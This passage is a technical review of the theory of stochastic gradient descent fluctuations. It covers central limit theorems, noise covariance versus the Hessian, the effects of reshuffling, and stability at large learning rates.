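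Real runs are finite, so it is useful to let the number of updates k grow as the learning rate η falls. *Gaussian Approximation and Concentration of Constant Learning-Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wei, Li, Lou and Wu, 2025) proves a central limit theorem of this kind for any fixed starting point. The run must be long enough that the effect of the starting point is small compared with the fluctuations. This effect decays like e^(−ηh_min k), where h_min is the smallest curvature, so it falls from 1 to √η in about log(1/η)/(2ηh_min) updates. For η = 0.01 and h_min = 1, that is 230 updates. Keslin and Wu discard more than 3 log(1/η)/(ηh_min) updates as burn-in, or about 1,400 in this example, so that the remaining effect is negligible even at the precision of their error bound.

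These theorems describe one iterate at a time. A user may instead want the probability that the parameters ever cross some boundary during a stretch of training, which depends on the joint distribution of many iterates. Keslin and Wu construct an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process alongside the SGD iterates and bound the largest gap between the two over a whole stretch of T/η updates after burn-in. If the gradient noise at θ* has a finite p-th moment for some p > 2, the gap, after division by √η, is of order

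η^(1/2 − 1/p),

up to logarithmic factors. With only a fourth moment this is η^(1/4), which falls slowly: a 10,000-fold cut in η reduces it by a factor of ten. The rate approaches √η as more moments become finite. For convergence of the path without a rate, a finite variance is enough.

Zantedeschi and Muthuraman's limit for the deviations from gradient flow also covers a whole path, which can begin far from the minimum. The Hessian and noise covariance in the limiting equation then change along the path. If the starting point is fixed, the deviations are therefore approximately normal even during the descent. The theorem requires the noise to have a finite fourth moment, and it does not establish a stationary distribution for a nonlinear problem.

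### How close to normal is the distribution at a finite learning rate?

A common measure of the error is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance between paired draws from two distributions, over all ways of pairing them. Wang and colleagues show that the distance between (θ − θ*)/√η in the stationary distribution and its normal limit is at most a constant times √η · log(1/η). Seo removes the logarithm, which leaves a bound of order √η. On the original scale of the parameters, Seo's bound is of order η, while the spread of the iterates is of order √η.

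Wang and colleagues' theorem allows unbounded independent noise with a finite third moment, plus a second component driven by a finite-state Markov chain. Seo's theorem requires bounded noise but allows the Markov chain that generates it to have infinitely many states, which includes independent bounded draws as a special case. For correlated noise, C in the Lyapunov equation has to include the covariances between different steps. Both theorems assume that the noise distribution does not depend on θ, so neither applies directly to ordinary mini-batch regression. Removing the logarithm makes only a modest difference in practice, because log(1/η) is about 7 at η = 0.001 and differences between the unknown constants could easily outweigh that factor.

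*How Accurately Can a Gaussian Approximate Stochastic Approximation Iterates?* (Haque, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows an additional noise component that grows with the distance from θ*. Its error bound after any finite number of updates is of order √η · log(1/η), plus a term that depends on the starting point and decays exponentially. The theorem also covers gradients that are less smooth near the minimum. If the nonlinear part of the gradient is of order |e|^(1+δ) for some δ below 1, an error of order η^(δ/2) dominates.

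#### Why the error is of order √η

The order √η cannot be improved in general, and one reason is that skewed gradient noise leaves some skewness in the iterates. For a linear recursion in a direction of curvature h, summing the third moments of the fading noise terms gives, for small ηh,

|skewness of θ_k| ≈ 0.94 · |s| · √(ηh/B),

where s is the skewness of a single example's gradient. With exponentially distributed noise (s = 2) and ηh = 0.01, the skewness is about 0.19 for B = 1 and 0.03 for B = 32. Larger batches therefore make the fluctuations more nearly normal as well as smaller, and steep directions are further from normal than flat ones with the same noise. Haque and colleagues prove the matching lower bound for skewed noise. In their simulations with exponential noise the error falls at the predicted rate. With uniform and Laplace noise, which are symmetric, it seems to fall like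 η instead, but they leave the proof to future work.

An asymmetric loss can cause an error of order √η in the normal approximation even when the noise is symmetric. Wang and colleagues give an example with standard normal noise and the gradient θ − ½(1 − cos θ). The nonlinear part of the gradient shifts the mean of the stationary distribution by an amount of order η, which becomes order √η when the iterates are divided by √η.

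Dependence between successive batches is a third source of error, and autocorrelations may not reveal it. In Seo's example, the noise is s_k(3 − s_{k−1})/2, where s_k is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each value is therefore ±1 after a positive value and ±2 after a negative one. The noise is symmetric and successive values are uncorrelated, but the sequence is asymmetric in time because negative values precede those of larger magnitude. This asymmetry shifts the expected value of sin(Y) from zero, its value under the normal limit, by about 0.20√η.

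Leaving the term ηHVH out of the small-step covariance adds a separate error of relative order η. This error matters less than skewness as η → 0, but it does not shrink as the batch size B grows, so it can be the main error when B is large and η is moderate.

#### Tail probabilities and variances

A small Wasserstein distance gives only weak control of tail probabilities. Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the stationary probability that the error in a given direction exceeds a and the corresponding normal probability. Their bound is of order η^(3/4) · √log(1/η) / a. At a = 2√η, with η = 10⁻⁴ and a constant of one, it equals 0.15, while the normal probability of exceeding two standard deviations is only 0.023. The actual difference may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee an accurate tail at this learning rate. Wei, Li, Lou and Wu bound errors in probabilities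 directly, which is closer to what a confidence region requires.

Convergence in distribution also does not guarantee that the variances converge. Li and Wu (2026), in *Moment-Accurate Gaussian Mixtures for Constant-Step Stochastic Approximation*, illustrate this with a standard normal variable that is replaced by the value R with probability 1/R². As R grows, the mixture converges to the standard normal, but its second moment converges to 2. If SGD made such rare excursions, the formula for the average excess loss would be wrong even though the normal limit was right.

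Li and Wu rule out this possibility with an energy argument. In the stationary distribution, the average descent from the gradient must balance the average increase from noise, and the leading term of that increase depends only on the noise near the critical points. The normal limit already accounts for this entire term, so the contribution of rare excursions must vanish in the limit. The covariance formula and the average excess loss (η/4B) tr C therefore hold to leading order under only three conditions, which are a finite noise variance, a bound on its growth, and continuity of the noise covariance at the critical points.

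| Result | Noise | Error after division by √η |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | independent, finite variance, same distribution everywhere | tends to zero, no rate |
| Wang and colleagues | independent with finite third moment, plus finite-state Markov noise | √η · log(1/η) in Wasserstein-1 distance |
| Seo | bounded, generated by a Markov chain | √η in Wasserstein-1 distance |
| Haque and colleagues | independent with finite third moment, plus a part that grows with distance from θ* | √η · log(1/η) in Wasserstein-1 distance, plus the effect of the start |
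| Keslin and Wu | may vary with θ, finite p-th moment at θ* | η^(1/2 − 1/p) for a whole path, up to logarithms |
| Li and Wu | may vary with θ, finite variance | tends to zero, including for variances |

### When the learning rate decreases

With a schedule η_k that falls to zero, the natural quantity is (θ_k − θ*)/√η_k. Because η_k falls, the division magnifies the error slightly more at every step. For η_k = η₀/k the extra factor is √((k + 1)/k), or about 1 + 1/(2k), while curvature multiplies the error by 1 − η₀h/k. The net factor is

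1 − (η₀h − ½)/k.

The rescaled error therefore settles only if η₀h > ½ in every direction (η₀h_min > ½). Below this threshold, the effect of the starting point decays like k^(−η₀h), which is slower than 1/√k. For η₀ = 1 and h = 0.1, reducing this effect tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times as many updates.

The magnification also changes the covariance. Let V be the limiting covariance of √k(θ_k − θ*). It solves a Lyapunov equation shifted by half the identity:

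(η₀H − ½I)V + V(η₀H − ½I) = η₀²C/B.

In the eigenbasis of H, the entries are V_ij = η₀²C_ij / (B[η₀(h_i + h_j) − 1]). In one dimension with B = 1, this is Lai and Yuan's variance formula, and their condition t < 2 is the same as η₀h > ½.

If the learning rate falls more slowly, as η₀k^(−a) with a between 0 and 1, the magnification is still of order 1/k, but the pull of the curvature is of order k^(−a), which is larger. The shift therefore disappears in the limit, where (θ_k − θ*)/√η_k has covariance Σ/B, as it does at a small constant rate.

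Li, Xiao and Yang (2023), in *Revisiting the Central Limit Theorems for the SGD-Type Methods*, put these cases into one theorem. For a strongly convex loss and a regular schedule, they define d₀ as the limit of (η_k − η_{k+1})/η_k². The limiting covariance W then solves

HW + WH − d₀W = C/B,

provided that d₀ is less than twice the strong-convexity constant. For η₀/k, d₀ = 1/η₀, and for slower power laws d₀ = 0. The learning rates have to tend to zero and have an infinite sum, but their squares need not have a finite sum. The theorem therefore covers η_k = k^(−0.3), which violates this classical requirement. It also covers some irregular schedules, for which the iterates are asymptotically normal once one divides by their actual covariance. Goldreich, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of SGD with a general learning-rate*, extend the theory towards schedules that engineers actually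 use, including cyclical rates and linear decay to zero.

The iterates can be nearly normal long before their covariance is close to its limit. For η_k proportional to k^(−a), Haque and colleagues find that the error of the limiting normal distribution falls like k^(−a/2) or k^(−(1−a)), whichever is slower. At a = 0.9 and k = one million, k^(−0.1) is still 0.25. Computing the covariance recursively for each k reduces the error to order k^(−0.45), or about 0.002, up to logarithms and constants. A correction that takes less computation replaces H with H − aI/(2kη_k) in the Lyapunov equation, which keeps the shift at its size for the current k. Its error at a = 0.9 is of order k^(−0.2), between the other two.

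#### Losses with kinks

A central limit theorem can hold without strong convexity everywhere. Flamand and Brunel (2026), in *Functional Central Limit Theorem for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, assume that the loss is convex, and that near θ* it is twice continuously differentiable with positive curvature. It may have kinks elsewhere. They also assume that the gradient grows at most linearly and that the noise variance is bounded. These assumptions cover the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to the data, whose loss is not strongly convex because it grows only linearly far from the data.

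For η_k = η₀/k, they follow the rescaled path (k/√n)(θ_k − θ*) as k/n = t increases, and show that it converges to the diffusion

dY = t⁻¹(I − η₀H)Y dt + η₀C^(1/2) dW

for batches of one. At t = 1 this gives the last iterate after n updates, and its covariance agrees with the shifted Lyapunov equation. Their theorem requires η₀h_min > 1, twice the usual threshold. The variance of the limiting process is already finite for η₀h_min > ½, so the stronger condition may be an artefact of the proof.

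Some constant-rate results also extend to losses with kinks. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent Quantile Estimators*, prove that when SGD estimates a quantile, its stationary distribution becomes normal as η → 0. To find the τ-quantile, SGD raises its estimate by ητ if the next observation is higher and lowers it by η(1 − τ) otherwise. Each observation's loss has a kink, but averaging over a continuous distribution smooths it out. At the quantile, the curvature of the averaged loss is the probability density f and the noise variance is τ(1 − τ), so the Lyapunov equation gives a stationary variance of ητ(1 − τ)/(2f) for small η.

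### What "local" means when the loss has several minima

Each minimum of a nonconvex loss has a basin, the set of points from which gradient flow leads to that minimum. If the noise is unbounded, a rare batch can carry the iterate into another basin, and in a confining landscape a chain that runs forever can visit all of them. Its stationary distribution then covers every minimum. If the chain spends half its time near each of two minima a distance 1 apart, the variance along the line between them is about 0.25, however small η is. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the variance around a single minimum was at most 0.0003. The limit "k → ∞, then η → 0" therefore can't describe the fluctuations around one minimum without some restriction.

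Zantedeschi and Muthuraman study only T/η updates and assume that the iterates stay in a bounded region throughout, with a probability that tends to one as η falls. For noise with light tails, the classical theory of Freidlin and Wentzell makes this plausible, because the typical time to leave a basin grows exponentially with B/η. The effect of the starting point within the basin fades after only about (1/η) log(1/η) updates. At small η, the iterates therefore have nearly the normal distribution of their current basin for a long period between these two times. This period may not exist if the barrier between basins is low compared with the fluctuations of the loss.

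The other restriction is to condition on the basin. Li and Wu assign each iterate to its nearest critical point and show that the stationary distribution is close to a mixture of normal distributions. If minimum j has Hessian H_j and noise covariance C_j, its component has covariance (η/B)Σ_j, where H_jΣ_j + Σ_jH_j = C_j. The mixture's error is small compared with √η, even in a distance that controls variances. They assume that the gradient pulls the iterates back from far away and that there are finitely many critical points, none of which has a direction of zero curvature. These assumptions exclude losses whose minima form a connected valley, as they often do in large networks.

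H_j and C_j determine the shape of the distribution around a minimum. The component's weight, which is the share of time the chain spends near that minimum, depends instead on the barriers and the noise along the routes between basins. The weights need not converge as η falls. The weight of a saddle point tends to zero if the noise acts along a direction in which the loss curves downward.

If the noise is bounded, the chain may be unable to leave some regions, and it then has several stationary distributions. Li and Wu simulated this in two dimensions, with a separate closed region around each of two equilibria. The variance differed between the regions, so a single pooled covariance would have been wrong for both. At η = 0.0025, the variance of the first coordinate divided by η was 0.01336 in one region and 0.01669 in the other, while the Lyapunov equation predicts 0.01333 and 0.01667.

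In practice, a user does not know which basin a run has reached. In *Stable convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for non-convex objectives*, Bonnerjee, Han and Wu propose fitting a mixture of normal distributions to the endpoints of many SGD runs. Each component estimates the centre and spread of the iterates around one minimum. Its share of the endpoints depends on where the runs started and how long they lasted, so it need not match that minimum's weight in the stationary distribution.

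## What is the noise covariance in a neural network, and do measured fluctuations fit the theory?

The Lyapunov equation predicts the spread of the iterates from the noise covariance C, so the prediction's accuracy depends on C. Many papers set C equal to the Hessian H, which makes the spread the same in every direction. This assumption is correct for some models and badly wrong for others. In trained networks, the order in which SGD processes the data also affects the spread.

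### How sampling sets the size of the noise

At a fixed θ, the noise of a mini-batch is the mean of B deviations, each the gradient of one example minus the average gradient. If the examples are drawn independently and each deviation has covariance C, the covariances add, so the sum has covariance BC and the mean has covariance C/B. This holds at any batch size and does not require normal gradients. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, found that the noise in neural networks looks more normal as batches grow.

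Draws without replacement from a fixed dataset of n examples are slightly dependent. The deviations a_i sum to zero over the dataset, so once a batch contains example i, the remaining examples have an average deviation of −a_i/(n − 1). Two draws in the same batch therefore have covariance −C/(n − 1), where C is now the average of a_i a_iᵀ over the dataset. A batch has B variances and B(B − 1) ordered pairs, which gives

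(1/B²) [BC − B(B − 1)C/(n − 1)] = (C/B) · (n − B)/(n − 1).

For large n, the last factor is about 1 − B/n, the earlier correction. If the algorithm samples with replacement, this correction disappears. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, point out that the noise then persists even at B = n.

Zantedeschi and Muthuraman reconcile this correction with the 1/B law for fresh data. For a given dataset, the noise covariance is C/B − C/n on average. The dataset's mean gradient also differs from the population gradient by a random amount with covariance C/n, and the two covariances add up to C/B. When a dataset is reused, the C/n part therefore affects the position of the training minimum instead of contributing to the noise.

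### Reshuffling makes the noise cancel

Most training code shuffles the dataset and then goes through it batch by batch, so that each epoch uses every example once. Let M = n/B be the number of batches per epoch. At a fixed θ, the M noise terms in an epoch sum to zero, so any two of them have correlation −1/(M − 1). Two batches j steps apart may or may not fall in the same epoch. Averaging over both cases, Kühn and Rosenow obtain the correlation

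−(M − j)/(M(M − 1)) for 1 ≤ j ≤ M,

and zero at longer distances. With 1,000 batches per epoch, none of these correlations exceeds 0.001 in size. But they are all negative, and over all earlier and later steps they add up to −1, which exactly cancels the correlation of 1 that each noise term has with itself.

The effect on the iterates depends on the relaxation time, which is 1/(ηh) steps in a direction of curvature h. If this is much shorter than an epoch, the cancellation barely begins, and the variance is ησ²/(2hB) as before. In a much flatter direction, the iterate combines the noise of many epochs, and each complete epoch contributes almost nothing. What remains is the excursion within the current epoch. After m of its M batches, the accumulated noise has variance of about (η²σ²/B) · m(1 − m/M), which rises until the middle of the epoch and then falls back to zero. Averaging over m gives

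v ≈ η²σ²M/(6B) = (η/B)² · nσ²/6.

This agrees with Kühn and Rosenow's formula for flat directions when there is no momentum. For a given σ², the variance in these directions does not depend on the curvature. It equals the variance predicted for independent draws at h = 3/(ηM) and is smaller than that prediction at lower curvatures. With η = 0.01 and M = 1,000, the crossover is at h = 0.3, and a direction of curvature 0.003 has one tenth of the standard deviation predicted for independent draws. Weights saved only at the ends of epochs would show even less spread.

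The standard deviation in these directions is proportional to η/B, not √(η/B). Lowering η at fixed n and B raises the crossover, so eventually every direction lies below it. This is consistent with the limit theorems, because for correlated noise C includes the covariances between steps, and with reshuffling these reduce C to zero. The √(η/B) law therefore holds for learning rates small enough for the linear approximation but large enough for the iterates to relax within an epoch.

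### When C equals H

The equality comes from an identity for probability models. Suppose the loss is −log p(z; θ), the negative log-likelihood. The density p integrates to one for every θ, and differentiating this fact twice gives

E[∇² log p] + E[∇log p (∇log p)ᵀ] = 0,

where the expectation is over data drawn from p itself. If the real data follow p at θ*, the first term is −H and the second is C, so C = H.

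If the model is misspecified, C need not equal H. For example, suppose a model assumes normal data with unknown mean θ and variance 1, while the true variance is 4. The loss is (z − θ)²/2 plus a constant, so H = 1, but the gradient, θ − z, has variance C = 4. Someone who assumed C = H would underestimate the standard deviation of the iterates by a factor of two.

The covariance of a mini-batch gradient is C/B in either case. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman tested this by fitting a logistic model to 50,000 observations generated from a probit model, which uses the normal distribution function to convert a linear score into a probability. At the best-fitting parameters, they drew 800 mini-batches of 256 examples and compared the covariance of the mini-batch gradients with the predicted C/B. The relative error was about 5%, which is roughly what chance alone would produce, because a variance estimated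 from 800 nearly normal draws has a relative standard error of √(2/800) = 5%.

The experiment uses gradients at one fixed point, so it does not test the spread of the iterates. It may also be a weak test of C against H. After rescaling, the logistic and probit curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, so the misspecification is mild and C and H are probably close.

### Label noise and perfect fits

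In linear regression with squared loss, the gradient noise covariance C at the minimum can be proportional to the Hessian H. Let y = xᵀθ* + ε, where the label noise ε has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of x. The gradient of ½(xᵀθ − y)² at θ* is −εx, and the Hessian of the expected loss is E[xxᵀ], so C = σ²H. The iterates then spread equally in all directions, by a distance proportional to σ. With σ = 0.1, they spread a tenth as far as they would if C equaled H. If the variance of the label noise depends on x, C is generally not proportional to H.

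Away from θ*, the model's own errors add to the gradient noise. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, calculate the average covariance of the mini-batch gradient for normal inputs and fresh data as

(1/B) [σ²H + tr(HV)H + HVH],

where V is the covariance of the iterates. Inserting the small-step value V = (ησ²/2B)I shows that the second term is η tr(H)/(2B) times the first. For η = 0.01 and tr(H) = 100, this is 1.6% at B = 32 but 50% at B = 1. Evaluating C at the minimum is therefore accurate at the larger batch size and poor at the smaller one.

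A model trained on a finite dataset fits part of the label noise. In linear regression with d parameters and n examples, the mean squared error at the training minimum averages σ²(1 − d/n), and the gradient noise shrinks roughly in proportion. When the parameters outnumber the examples, the model can fit every label and C = 0. Gross and colleagues studied a linear network with slightly more examples than parameters and found that the eigenvalues of C deviate notably from those of H, so rescaling H by the remaining error does not give the right noise covariance.

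A nonlinear network that reaches zero training loss also has C = 0, because no example's loss can fall any further. Ziyin and colleagues point out that the Hessian is unlikely to be zero there, so C = H probably doesn't hold.

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct label, which approaches zero without reaching it. In two-class logistic regression, the gradient noise shrinks faster than the curvature as this happens. An example whose correct label has probability 1 − δ contributes δ²xxᵀ to the average squared gradient and δ(1 − δ)xxᵀ to the Hessian. If δ is 0.01 for every example, the noise is about a hundred times weaker than the curvature, even though both matrices give the inputs the same relative weights. C and H can therefore have similar shapes in a trained classifier but differ greatly in size.

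Measurements in image classifiers suggest that the two matrices have a similar shape but are not equal. According to Kühn and Rosenow, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization and generalization*, found no exact match in any of several architectures but did find a high cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between the matrices when each is treated as a long vector of entries, and it equals one if they are proportional. Kühn and Rosenow also cite measurements by Guodong Zhang and colleagues (2019), which showed a close match in a convolutional network and a looser one in a transformer.

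A high cosine similarity between C and H mostly reflects the steepest directions, because their entries are the largest. At 0.96, which Kühn and Rosenow describe as typical of real networks, the part of C that is not proportional to H is 28% as large as C. Spread over many flat directions, this part could easily be larger than the curvature there. When they simulated SGD in 500 dimensions with C and H at this similarity, the variances predicted from C ∝ H were accurate except in the very flattest directions.

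### Does the shape of the noise carry over to the iterates?

The earlier collapse of the rescaled loss onto one level could not distinguish between noise matrices with the same trace. To address this, Zantedeschi and Muthuraman ran another experiment on the same ten-dimensional quadratic problem. They compared a random noise matrix with one that had the same trace but equal noise in all directions, using a batch size of 64 and 800 runs for each matrix. They measured the variance of the iterates along the three directions in which the random matrix had the most noise.

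| Direction, by strength of noise | Measured variance ratio | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Second | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| Third | 1.35 | 1.33 |

Each ratio compares the runs with the random matrix to the runs with uniform noise. With 800 runs, its standard error is about 7% if the two sets of runs are independent, so all three measurements are consistent with the predictions. The experiment used learning rates proportional to 1/k, but the predictions come from the Lyapunov equation for a constant rate. The correct equation for 1/k rates has a shift that increases the variance by 71% in the flattest direction of this problem and by less than 1% in the steepest. Much of this increase cancels in the ratios because it affects both sets of runs. The result is good evidence that the shape of C affects the distribution of the iterates as the linear theory predicts, though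 the problem was exactly quadratic and the noise matrix was known.

### Weight fluctuations in trained networks

In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) got very different results from a trained network. Their main example was a small classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Late in training, they recorded the 2,500 weights between these layers for ten epochs and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the weights varied most. The weights drifted steadily along the leading direction. Along each of the other directions, they measured the flatness F, the width of the interval over which the loss stays below e ≈ 2.72 times its minimum.

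The weights fluctuated less in flatter directions, with a variance roughly proportional to F⁻⁴, where F is the flatness, at several batch sizes and learning rates. Near the minimum, the loss curvature h in each direction is proportional to 1/F², so the variance grew roughly as h². For independent noise, the theory predicts the same variance in every direction if C = H, and a larger variance in flatter directions if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

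If the noise variance is instead proportional to h^γ, the stationary variance is proportional to h^(γ−1), so a stationary variance proportional to h² would require γ = 3. A simple model that Kühn and Rosenow describe can give γ = 2. In it, every example's loss has the same Hessian H but a different minimum. The noise from an example is then H times the displacement of its minimum, and C is proportional to H² if the minima scatter equally in all directions. The predicted stationary variance is then still proportional to h.

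| Noise | Variance in terms of curvature | Variance in terms of flatness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, same strength everywhere | 1/h | F² |
| Independent, C ∝ H | constant | constant |
| Independent, C ∝ H² | h | F⁻² |
| Reshuffled, C ∝ H, below the crossover | h | F⁻² |
| Reshuffled, C ∝ H², below the crossover | h² | F⁻⁴ |

#### Short observation windows

Feng and Tu explain the relation by treating each mini-batch as a separate loss with its own minimum. In a flat direction these minima lie further apart, but each pulls on the weights more weakly, and the weaker pull outweighs the greater distance. From these mini-batch losses they estimate a noise variance proportional to F⁻², and so to the curvature, as under C ∝ H. They then argue that the weights have too little time to relax, because the loss and hence its curvature are very small. The variance of the weights then depends only on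 the noise, as in the early random-walk phase, and is also proportional to F⁻². The predicted relation has the right direction but an exponent of 2 instead of 4. Feng and Tu suggest that the difference comes from their averaging approximation and from nonlinear effects they neglected.

#### Reshuffling and the choice of directions

Kühn and Rosenow attribute the reduced variance in flat directions to reshuffling. They trained LeNet, a convolutional network with about 137,000 parameters, on the image dataset CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly. They then trained it for 20 more epochs of 1,000 batches each at a constant learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁴, and measured the fluctuations along the 5,000 eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest curvature. They used momentum, which lowers the crossover curvature, in this case to about 0.43. Only 35 eigenvectors had a larger curvature.

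Above the crossover, the results agreed with the usual prediction of equal variance in all directions. Below it, the variance was proportional to h^1.08, close to the predicted h. The variance of the individual weight updates, which should be proportional to the gradient noise, grew like h^1.07. The exponents therefore probably differ from 1 because C is not exactly proportional to H, and the predicted effect of reshuffling fits even better than the 1.08 alone suggests. In a ResNet-20, a deeper network, the agreement was looser, with exponents of 0.82 for the weights and 0.97 for the updates, and the measurement covered only 400 directions.

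The best evidence for this explanation is a control experiment in which the algorithm drew examples with replacement during the measurement. The negative correlations disappeared, and the variance became constant over a much wider range of curvatures. The variance still fell in the flattest directions, which Kühn and Rosenow attribute to the limited window of 20,000 steps. Feng and Tu's explanation therefore seems to apply in those directions, while reshuffling explains most of the reduction at intermediate curvatures.

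Kühn and Rosenow also argue that PCA exaggerates the relation. It selects directions in which the weights happened to vary a lot during the recording, and the recording is short compared with the number of weights. They simulated 12,000 steps of SGD in 2,500 dimensions with the same curvature and noise in every direction, and PCA still showed large differences in variance. Random-matrix theory predicts that the largest PCA variance would be about seven times the smallest even if the 12,000 points were independent, and successive iterates are far from independent.

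Such errors can steepen an existing relation with flatness, but they cannot create one when all directions are equally flat. In the first convolutional layer of LeNet, the variance grew like h^1.02 along the Hessian's eigenvectors and like h^1.54 along the PCA directions. In terms of flatness, the exponent changes from about −2 to about −3, which accounts for roughly half of the gap between the predicted F⁻² and the reported F⁻⁴. The rest might come from noise that grows faster than the curvature or from differences between the networks, but these measurements cannot separate the two.

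#### Coupling between layers

An inverse relation can also arise without the correlated batches that reshuffling produces. Gross and colleagues derive one for a two-layer linear network trained on synthetic normal data, mainly using sampling with replacement. The gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other, and this coupling can make both the noise and the curvature differ between directions. Gross and colleagues find that the inverse relation requires the coupling. In a single-layer network, the fluctuations can still be wider in some directions than in others, but the curvature is effectively the same in all of them, so the width of the fluctuations is unrelated to flatness. The derivation does not establish how much of the inverse relation in a nonlinear classifier comes from this coupling.

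#### How far the agreement extends

Kühn and Rosenow repeated the LeNet measurements at five learning rates, five batch sizes and five momentum settings, with five random seeds each. The crossover and the longest correlation time followed the predicted formulas well, although the deviations were larger than the differences between seeds. Over the 5,000 measured directions, the reduced variance makes the predicted excess training loss due to fluctuations 62% lower than it would be if every direction had the variance of the steep ones.

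LeNet's weights kept drifting, almost linearly over the 20 epochs, instead of reaching a stationary distribution, and Kühn and Rosenow subtracted this drift before calculating the variances. Over longer periods the drift changes speed and direction, which could make the variance in flat directions larger than predicted. The measurements therefore support the linear theory as a description of fluctuations around a slowly moving centre. They also leave out about 132,000 of the network's directions, most of which are flatter than any that Kühn and Rosenow measured.

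## How do large learning rates, momentum and Adam change the distribution?

The covariance (η/B)Σ applies to plain SGD with small steps. Engineers often train networks with learning rates close to the largest stable value, and they usually add momentum or use Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient. On a quadratic loss, balancing curvature against noise still gives the covariance in most of these cases, but the ratio η/B alone no longer determines its size.

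### Finite steps

In a direction of curvature h, one update multiplies the variance v by (1 − ηh)² and adds η²σ²/B. The small-step calculation replaced (1 − ηh)² with 1 − 2ηh. Keeping the term in η² and solving v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²σ²/B gives

v = ησ² / (B · h(2 − ηh)).

This is 2/(2 − ηh) times the small-step value ησ²/(2hB).

| ηh | Variance relative to the small-step value | Correlation of successive iterates |
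|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 1.9 | 20 | −0.9 |

At ηh = 1, each step removes the old error completely, leaving only the noise of the latest batch. The iterates then have the same distribution around θ* as the noise of a single mini-batch, up to scale, so they are normal only if that noise is. Above ηh = 1, each step overshoots the minimum, and at ηh = 2 it reverses the error without shrinking it, so the variance grows without limit. Just below ηh = 2, the iterate again combines many noise terms, now with alternating signs, so its distribution is closer to normal. At ηh = 1.9, its skewness is only about 5% of that of the batch noise.

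In many dimensions, the exact equation HV + VH − ηHVH = (η/B)C has the solution

V_ij = (η/B) · C_ij/(h_i + h_j − ηh_i h_j)

in the eigenbasis of H. The term in η² changes the shape of the distribution as well as its size. If C = H, the variance in direction i is η/(B(2 − ηh_i)), so the iterates spread furthest in the steepest directions instead of equally in all of them. The average excess loss becomes the sum of ηC_ii/(2B(2 − ηh_i)) over directions, so the Hessian no longer cancels.

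Liu and colleagues checked the exact one-dimensional formula with 10,000 simulated runs at each learning rate. It matched the measured variance up to the point of divergence, while the small-step formula was acceptable only for ηh below 1. The exact formula also held for heavy-tailed and skewed noise.

Zantedeschi and Muthuraman's ten-dimensional simulations at ηh_max = 0.5 matched the exact equation, and their total error was only about 8% above the small-step level. The steepest direction should have 33% more variance than the small-step formula predicts, but most of the other directions should barely differ from the prediction.

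### Curvature that varies between examples

These formulas assume that every batch has the same curvature. In reality, each example has its own loss with its own curvature, and a mini-batch uses the average over its B examples. Let the per-example curvature have mean h and variance ω². The curvature of a batch then has variance ω²/B, and the variance of the iterates satisfies

v = [(1 − ηh)² + η²ω²/B] v + η²σ²/B.

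The new term exists because squaring the random factor 1 − ηh_batch gives a larger average than squaring its mean. The solution is

v = ησ² / (B[2h − η(h² + ω²/B)]),

which is finite only if

η < 2h/(h² + ω²/B).

Variation in curvature between examples therefore enlarges the fluctuations and lowers the largest stable learning rate. Both effects weaken as the batch size B grows. In one-dimensional linear regression with standard normal inputs, an example's curvature is x², which has mean h = 1 and variance ω² = 2. The stability limit on the learning rate η is then 2/3 for B = 1 and 1.88 for B = 32, compared with 2 for the full gradient. At η = 0.5 and B = 1, the variance of the iterates is four times the small-step value, whereas the formula that assumes fixed curvature gives a factor of 1.33.

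Mulayoff and Michaeli (2024), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, solved the general problem for a finite dataset, under the assumption that no example's loss curves downwards at the minimum. They take B distinct examples per batch and draw the batches independently. With p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)), which is close to 1/B for large n, their covariance formula is equivalent to the equation

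HV + VH − η[(1 − p)HVH + p · mean(H_i V H_i)] = ηpC,

where H_i is the Hessian of example i and the mean runs over the dataset. They also derived the exact learning rate above which the mean squared error of the linearised iterates diverges. This limit never falls as B increases. It is the same as for an algorithm that takes a single-example step with probability p and a full-gradient step otherwise. In one dimension this is easy to verify, since both algorithms multiply the mean squared error by (1 − ηh)² + pη²ω².

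Mulayoff and Michaeli argue that a moderate batch makes SGD about as stable as gradient descent, because p is about 1/B. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, starting with large weights and gradually raising η so that training would end close to the stability limit. For B ≥ 32, the largest curvature at the end of training was nearly 2/η, as for gradient descent, but for small batches it was well below that.

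A batch of 32 is not always enough, however. In linear regression with d independent standard normal inputs, a large error in one direction adds noise to all the others, and the limit is

η < 2/(1 + (d + 1)/B).

For d = 1,000 and B = 32, this limit is 0.062, about 1/32 of the limit for the full gradient. A batch of about 9,000 is needed to bring it within 10% of the full-gradient limit. The general bound in Mulayoff and Michaeli's paper gives the same number for this problem, and they point out that the batch size needed grows with the variance of the per-example Hessians. Their digit networks evidently have much less of this variance than the regression example.

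Near the limit, rare batches can dominate the mean square. The iterates may still have a stationary distribution but with infinite variance, in which case its tails follow a power law.

### Networks that train close to the limit

These corrections matter mainly when training runs near the stability limit. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent typically reaches this limit. The largest curvature h_max rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value while the loss continues to fall. With mini-batches, h_max usually levels off at a lower value, and they left open which quantity determines it.

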